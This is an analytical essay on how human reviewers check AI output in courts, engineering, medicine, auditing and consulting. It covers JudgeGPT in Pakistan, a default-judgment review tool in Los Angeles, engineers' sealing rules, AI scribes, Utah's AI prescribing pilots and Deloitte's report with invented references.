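The true uncertainty is much larger than that. The estimate covers only the 487 judges who trained in March 2024 and a single year of results. It compares districts that had more trained judges with districts that had fewer, and doesn't use the control group, which started its course in February 2025. The number of judges who volunteered in each district was not randomized, so districts with more trained judges may have had keener judges and been improving anyway. The researchers found no significant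 differences between the districts beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Cases resolved nationally also rose by half in 2024, from 3.3 million to 5.0 million. The analysis subtracts the average rise per district, but the same percentage increase adds far more cases in a large court than in a small one. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges in each district. When they measured exposure by the logarithm of the number of trained judges, the estimate was still positive, but its 95% range just included zero. Their summary statistics also list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which are impossible values for a share. This may be a labelling error, but they don't explain it.

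The size of the effect is hard to believe too. By the paper's calculation, each trained judge resolved about 38 extra cases a month, a third more than usual. But JudgeGPT's logs show only about ten conversations a month per account from March to August 2024, so each conversation would have to account for nearly four extra cases. This isn't impossible, because a judge can reuse a good template many times, but the true effect is probably smaller. The paper also relies on the 38-case figure for its estimate that courts save more than $38 in salaries for every dollar spent running the tool.

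### What happened to quality

Faster courts are an improvement only if the quality of their rulings doesn't fall. Mehmood and colleagues found slightly fewer appeals where more judges had trained. At median exposure, the drop was about 0.17 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4, and was only marginally statistically significant. Appeals are an indirect measure of quality because many mistakes go unchallenged, and these appeals went to other judges in the same trial courts. It may be years before anyone can count how often higher courts reverse the rulings.

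The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion higher in 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group. The sample was only 259 judges, and a test suited to a sample that small could not rule out that the training had no effect. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 pairs, and the model agreed with them about as often (71%) as they agreed with each other (73%). The criteria were clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. They did not include looking up the cited cases, so an opinion could score well and still cite a case that doesn't exist.

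An AI-text detector classified about 15% of the control group's writing as AI-generated. The estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher for trained judges and 28 points higher for judges with access only, though both estimates are very uncertain. Judges in the control group clearly used AI too, and 55% of those who answered the survey said they often used it in their judicial work. The experiment therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges were already using.

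The researchers classified JudgeGPT conversations from the judges' prompts alone, so they have no count of its errors, such as wrong statements of law or invented citations. They had the chat histories and many of the opinions, but they do not report how much of JudgeGPT's text judges copied into their rulings or whether they edited it first. The researchers warn in an appendix that access without training may reduce the quality of opinions. Their reported results don't support that warning, since the estimate for the access-only group is positive, though very uncertain.

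Pakistan's Supreme Court told judges in 2024 that they must verify any references JudgeGPT gives them. The experiment didn't measure whether they did, or whether they read the rulings they signed. Opening every case cited in 200 of the submitted opinions would be an inexpensive way to start checking.

### Why debt cases get so little scrutiny

In a default judgment, the plaintiff wins because the defendant did not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which is also testing Learned Hand, sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases to its staff each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. The paper studies cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. When the defendant doesn't respond,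 the court's staff may be the only people who could notice that a debt is too old to enforce or that the buyer can't show it owns the debt.

The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the plaintiff should have corrected first. The most serious category contains only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be as low as 2% or as high as 8%. At 4%, about 1,200 people a year would lose cases that the court should have rejected, although some of them may well have owed the money.

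The law students who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 cases a year would take 7,000 hours instead of 2,000, which would require roughly three more full-time reviewers. That seems a modest expense for a court of this size. The researchers reply that the number of cases is rising and that debt buyers may use AI to file even more.

### How the Default Assistant works

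The tool, called the Default Assistant, breaks the review into seven requirements and gives a recommendation on each. It converts the filings to text and retrieves the pages most relevant to each requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement. A program searches the original file for each quotation, replaces it with the exact wording it finds, and discards any it can't locate. After this check, the model marks the requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages.

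This order of work makes it very hard for the tool to show a reviewer an invented quotation, but the model can still misread a real passage or miss a page that contradicts it. If a declaration gives one date for the last payment and an account statement gives another, the tool may accurately quote the wrong date.

To test the tool, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students would see the tool's recommendations.

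| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and within the four-year limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance proved as of when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Each change of ownership proved | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
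| Sworn declaration from someone with personal knowledge | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, students with the tool were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% without it, and they took 26% less time. Among the individual items, only the improvements on last payment, balance and address were statistically significant. The researchers also replaced defendants' names with names typical of different races and genders, and the tool's accuracy barely changed.

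Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) says the tool reduced errors by 53% and time by 33%. In an earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, those were the best statistically significant results for any single requirement, and the average gains were smaller.

### How many defects did the students catch?

Accuracy overstates performance here because most of the filings are sound. Only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect in the chain of ownership, so someone who approved every case without reading it would have scored 97% on that requirement, higher than the students, the tool, or the two together.

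The number of defects caught is more informative, because an absent defendant needs the court to catch them. Students with the tool caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the plaintiff asked for too much, compared with 11 for students without it. Of the 11 defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, students with the tool caught nine and those without it caught eight. Students with the tool caught slightly fewer of the 19 address defects, 12 compared with 13, and each group caught three of the six ownership defects. Apart from excessive requests, most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound cases, which saves plaintiffs and staff some trouble.

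The tool was wrong on about 7% of requirements, or roughly one error every two cases. Students caught most of them, but accepted some errors that students working without the tool would have avoided. Errors this frequent probably kept the students alert, so the experiment can't show how carefully staff would check a more accurate version.

### What protects against automation bias

Worledge and colleagues designed the Default Assistant with automation bias in mind. A reviewer has to enter a decision on each point, can open the relevant page with one click, and can reject the recommendation. The tool largely meets the standard set out in Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates*, which argues that a court should be able to see what such a system reviewed, which rule it applied and why it did or didn't flag a problem.

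The experiment can't show that the citations made the difference, because no group saw recommendations without them. The researchers also don't report how often students opened the cited pages. Citations may give false assurance, as with the physicians who accepted most of a model's wrong answers when a source seemed to support them. Checking should be easier here because a payment date is either on the page or not, whereas a medical source may only partly support an answer.

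Some of the students' success may have had nothing to do with AI. Even students without the tool rejected defective cases more often than the court had. They had more time, and they worked from a checklist that is not part of the court's standard procedure but that the court could adopt immediately.

The tool may not save the court time either. The reported figures imply that students spent about 5.8 minutes on the seven requirements without it and 4.3 minutes with it, which is still longer than the attorneys' average of four minutes per case. Experienced staff would be faster, but the tool is more likely to improve a rushed review than to shorten it.

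The court had not adopted the tool for routine use when the paper appeared. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding in August to pilot and evaluate the tool with the court. The researchers plan to study it for a year before any permanent deployment and have not yet published results from live cases.

### Helping to write and helping to check

JudgeGPT helps a judge write, so its mistakes can end up in a ruling unless she notices them. The Default Assistant helps staff check what a party wrote, so if it misses a defect, the court is no worse off than before as long as someone still checks the document too. If staff start skipping whatever the tool marks as satisfied, they will approve defects they might otherwise have caught.

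The Default Assistant is also easier to test, because California law lists the requirements and the answers are in the case file. Most contested rulings have no such list, but parts of them could be checked similarly. A program that searched the case file and the statute for every quotation in a draft order would probably have flagged the four phrases that Judge Wingate's order wrongly attributed to Mississippi's law.

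The researchers in Pakistan followed real judges for much longer than the four hours the students worked, but they did not count errors. The Los Angeles researchers counted errors carefully, but only among students reviewing cases the court had already decided. In their year-long study, they could have someone independently recheck a random sample of requests that staff approve, including requirements the tool marked as satisfied. That would show whether the staff's checking gets worse as they come to trust the tool.

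## Approval rules for engineers, doctors and auditors

A court that handles 30,000 similar requests a year can learn a lot by rechecking a random sample of them, but engineers don't approve bridge drawings by checking a sample. Other professions had rules on signing long before language models existed, and some of those rules require the signer to have directed the work as well as read it.

### The engineer's seal

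In the United States, plans for most large buildings and public works need a licensed engineer's seal, and an engineer may seal only work that was under her "responsible charge". NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template from the national council of state licensing boards, defines that term as "direct control and personal supervision". The model binds engineers only in states that adopt it, and the states' versions differ.

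Checking a finished design usually isn't enough for an engineer to approve it. In *Responsible Charge*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer to take part "from conception to completion". *BER Case 20-06*, an opinion from the society's ethics board, quotes the policy as saying that reviewing documents afterwards, without involvement in the design, does not qualify as responsible charge. It also cites an engineer who was not in responsible charge of an alarm manufacturer's work because the engineer had neither supervised the manufacturer nor helped with the initial design.

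The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Professional Conduct* (2025) does not allow an engineer to use her seal on the basis of "casual review or inspection of prepared plans", or by merely assuming responsibility for work she did not control. People who sign documents unread often offer that second justification, promising to take the blame if something is wrong.

The rules are this strict mainly because a drawing leaves out much of the thinking behind it. It shows the size of a beam but may not show the loads the designer assumed or the alternatives he rejected. A reviewer can use the wrong load, do the calculation correctly, and conclude that the beam is strong enough. An engineer who took part from the start is more likely to know where the load came from.

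But the strict rule can also exclude a reviewer who joins late and redoes every calculation. Some states make exceptions. A Utah statute, quoted by Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal someone else's plans after a thorough review and any necessary corrections, if a licensed engineer or architect prepared them. The New Mexico Administrative Code has a similar provision for work that another licensed engineer has sealed. Neither provision helps much with an AI design, because no licensed person prepared it.

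California is more flexible. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1*, an engineer need only have "made, or reviewed and approved" the decisions and known the project well enough to do so. A board can test this by asking her about the design criteria, the methods and the alternatives. Her answers seem a better test than the date she joined the project, though the two are related. Nebraska requires involvement throughout. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects (2025) says it wrote its rules to prevent "plan stamping", in which a licensee arrives at the end and applies a seal. The licensee has to prove that she supervised the work.

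The best-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two walkways in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one, doubling the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers' firm approved those drawings, but nobody there calculated whether the connections would hold. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. A state appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988.

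Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, much as Cranford left citations to the partner who had added them. The case supports careful checking at least as much as early involvement, because a calculation from the fabricator's finished drawings would have shown the danger.

### Sealing a design that AI generated

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025 that tells engineers to perform "independent checks" on AI output before using it and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions. In January, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting a national rise in AI-generated plans. Idaho has not made the statement law. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, welcomes suitable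 tools in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI* (2026) but warns that using one does not reduce an engineer's accountability.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires more in its AI guidelines, approved in July 2025. An engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, oversee all the data that goes in, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. She should also keep records of inputs, outputs and calculations. It makes more sense to read the requirement to reproduce the output as a duty to be able to reach and defend the same result by another method. Read literally, it could rule out designs too complex to work through by hand, although engineers have relied on conventional analysis software for decades.

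An ethics case in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an environmental engineer who used AI for a groundwater report and design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but the designs only at a high level. The ethics board did not object to AI drafting tools in themselves, but it concluded that the high-level check of the designs fell short of responsible charge.

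An engineer who sets the loads, chooses a steel frame and asks an AI tool to compare three beam layouts is still directing the work. If she instead types in a short brief and gets back a complete building design, Wisconsin's rule is a serious obstacle, because responsible charge there excludes delegating "any decision requiring professional judgment". She could go back through the design and make each decision herself, but the tool would then save her little more than drawing time.

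### Clinical notes that a doctor must sign

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the note for the patient's medical record. US hospital rules require the person responsible for the care to authenticate each entry. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has an instruction on human scribes. Under that instruction, the doctor's signature affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided". Medicare's reviewers must look for the doctor's signature and not require the scribe's, so they depend on the doctor having checked the note.

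Doctors don't have to direct the drafting as engineers do, but they have an advantage over a lawyer reading someone else's research, because they were at the visit and can compare the note with what they remember. This works best right after the visit, and much less well in the evening with 20 notes waiting.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in AI-drafted notes and found that 1.47% contained something the consultation did not support. They classed 44% of those errors as major. The omission rate was 3.45%. If each note had 25 sentences and the errors were independent, about 31% of notes would contain an unsupported statement and about 15% a major one. Errors probably cluster, so the true shares would be lower. The tests also covered many versions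 of the software, including some that did worse than a finished product should.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 238 physicians, found that one scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with usual practice, while a second made no clear difference. The saving was small partly because physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. They also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, but they could report only the errors they noticed. The amount of editing wouldn't show how often drafts are wrong either, since a doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is accurate or because she hasn't read it.

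Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review all the records it creates. Australia's health regulator makes practitioners responsible for checking the accuracy of notes from AI scribes. Both duties cover the whole note, but neither specifies what to compare it with. If a note states that the patient has no allergies when nobody asked, the sentence looks normal. To catch the error, the doctor has to remember that she never asked, or check the transcript if the clinic has kept it.

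### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing an approach in which not everything has to be reviewed. A 2024 law allows the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) to temporarily waive particular state rules so that companies can try out AI. In October 2026 the office let Nolla Health's app issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app uses images of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. It doesn't treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

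Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The company gives a somewhat different account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). It says two physicians independently approve each of the early prescriptions, and in the last stage physicians review a 10% sample each month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

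If these reviews find no errors in the first 100 cases, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. When the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The calculation assumes that the physicians notice every error, which the radiology experiments give good reason to doubt.

| Cases reviewed with no error found | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half |
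|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The number of cases in the sample matters much more than the percentage. A 10% sample contains 100 prescriptions if the app writes 1,000 a month, but only ten if it writes 100. Finding no errors in ten prescriptions is very little evidence that the app is accurate, although the company can combine results from several months. Even a sample of 100 can easily miss rare errors. If five of 1,000 prescriptions are seriously wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one, and on average it misses nine-tenths of them. The separate review of side effects should catch some of the missed errors, but only if patients report their side effects.

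The 95% target is fairly loose too. A company that got exactly 95 agreements in 100 would pass, even though the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases, which still allows up to about 20 disagreements among 500 patients. Many of these may be differences in preference, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

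The agreement rate also depends on who is judging. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and that the state has begun an independent review. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs*, agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's target. If the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, the rate could only go up.

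Even a careful reviewer may have only the information the app was given. If a patient forgets to mention that she is pregnant, the app may recommend a cream she shouldn't use, and a physician who reads the same questionnaire will agree. To find such errors, someone would have to contact a sample of patients and ask the questions again.

In the first stage, the physician approves each prescription beforehand and can stop it from reaching the patient. In the second, she reviews it afterwards and can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has used the cream for a week. Once sampling starts, she never sees most of the prescriptions, so her review provides evidence about the system rather than a judgment about each patient. Open sampling at least gives a more accurate picture of how much checking takes place than Cigna's PxDx process, in which doctors signed every denial in seconds.

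Utah makes up for the missing signatures partly by putting responsibility on the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and bars its terms of use from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The agreement also states that Utah isn't endorsing the product. Liability gives Nolla a reason to look for errors that the samples miss, though a patient whose acne doesn't improve is unlikely to sue over a $4.99 subscription.

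Acne cream is a sensible place to try this, because mistakes are usually mild and patients can see whether the treatment works. The same plan would be harder to defend for heart drugs. Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure and diabetes. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot's review stages are larger, with 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Utah's medical licensing board still asked the state to suspend that pilot in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. Law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the Nolla app is a medical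 device that needs federal review, since a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

### How auditors share out the checking

The partner in charge of a company's audit can't personally recheck the work of a large team, and the standards don't require it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) makes the partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the team, but lets experienced team members do part of the supervising. Under its standard AS 1201, supervisors tell staff the objectives of their tasks. They then review whether the staff did and documented the work, whether the work met its objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. Riskier work and less capable staff require closer supervision.

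A companion standard, AS 1215, requires the file to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did and concluded. A separate reviewer must evaluate the team's significant judgments before the firm issues its report. The international standard, ISA 220, focuses the partner's own review on significant matters and judgments, and explicitly mentions automation bias.

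This arrangement would have shown that nobody at Butler Snow checked the citations Reeves added. It still relies on staff keeping the file honestly. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged the audit firm BF Borgers with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. According to the Commission, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates, and recorded reviews by the partner and the second reviewer that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop practising before the Commission. A file that looks complete is weak evidence of checking if nobody outside the firm inspects it, and a language model could produce a convincing one even faster.

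Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. When the PCAOB's staff asked audit firms about generative AI in 2024, the firms said that people remained responsible for work they did with it and that supervisors would still review that work. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting AI tools, along with a review of the six largest firms. The review found that the firms often tracked how much staff used their automated tools but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. This gap is surprising because auditors test other companies' controls. A firm could measure the effect by having people redo a random sample of the tool's work each year and counting the differences.

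### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Deloitte audits companies under rules like these, but its consultants can deliver a report without following them. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the employment department, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also contained other invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

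Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosing that the team had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. Butler Snow had a similar argument, that its legal propositions were right anyway. The department's argument is a little stronger, because the recommendations also rested on the consultants' own examination of the system. But readers could not rely on the report's references to learn why it made those recommendations.

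No licensing rule required a named consultant to certify the report. The department's main protection was its contract, and it learned of the errors because an outsider happened to know the literature. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. If all 14 missing entries were false, someone who checked ten references at random would have had about a 66% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is much less likely to catch the errors of a tool that makes a serious mistake in one case in 200.

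A government could require in its contracts that a named person sign to confirm that someone has opened every source and checked every quotation. At ten minutes each, checking 141 references would take less than 24 hours and cost very little compared with the fee.

### Direct the work, review all of it, or review a sample

| Who approves | Must the signer direct the work? | Must the signer review all of it? | Is a sample enough? |
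|---|---|---|---|
| US engineer | Usually; California also accepts informed review and approval | Yes, in effect | No |
| Doctor signing an AI-drafted note | No, but she provided the care | Yes | No |
| Physician in the Nolla pilot, first 100 patients | No | Yes, before the patient gets the prescription | No |
| Physician in the Nolla pilot, after 500 patients | No | No | Yes, plus side effects and escalations |
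| Audit partner | Yes, partly through others | No, mainly the significant matters | Not by itself; others review the rest |
| Government consultant | Only if the contract says so | Only if the contract says so | Only if the contract says so |

Lawyers' rules are most like auditors' rules, because a partner can delegate much of the checking but remains responsible for the result. But auditors have to record who reviewed what, whereas a law firm usually has to work that out after a judge complains.

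The rules differ partly because errors are easier to see in some finished products than in others. An engineer has to take part early because a drawing can hide a bad assumption, while a doctor can wait to review the finished draft because she already knows what happened in the consultation. Sampling makes sense when there are many similar cases, each mistake does little harm, and somebody will act on the results. Legal briefs meet the first condition at best. A firm may file hundreds of them, but one invented case can make a client lose the motion.

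These rules also assume that the signer has enough time. An engineer who directs the design of one building can know it well. If AI lets her take on ten, she may attend every meeting and approve every change but understand each design less well than she used to. California's test would reveal this if the board questioned her about one of the designs, but attendance records, which are easier to collect, would not.
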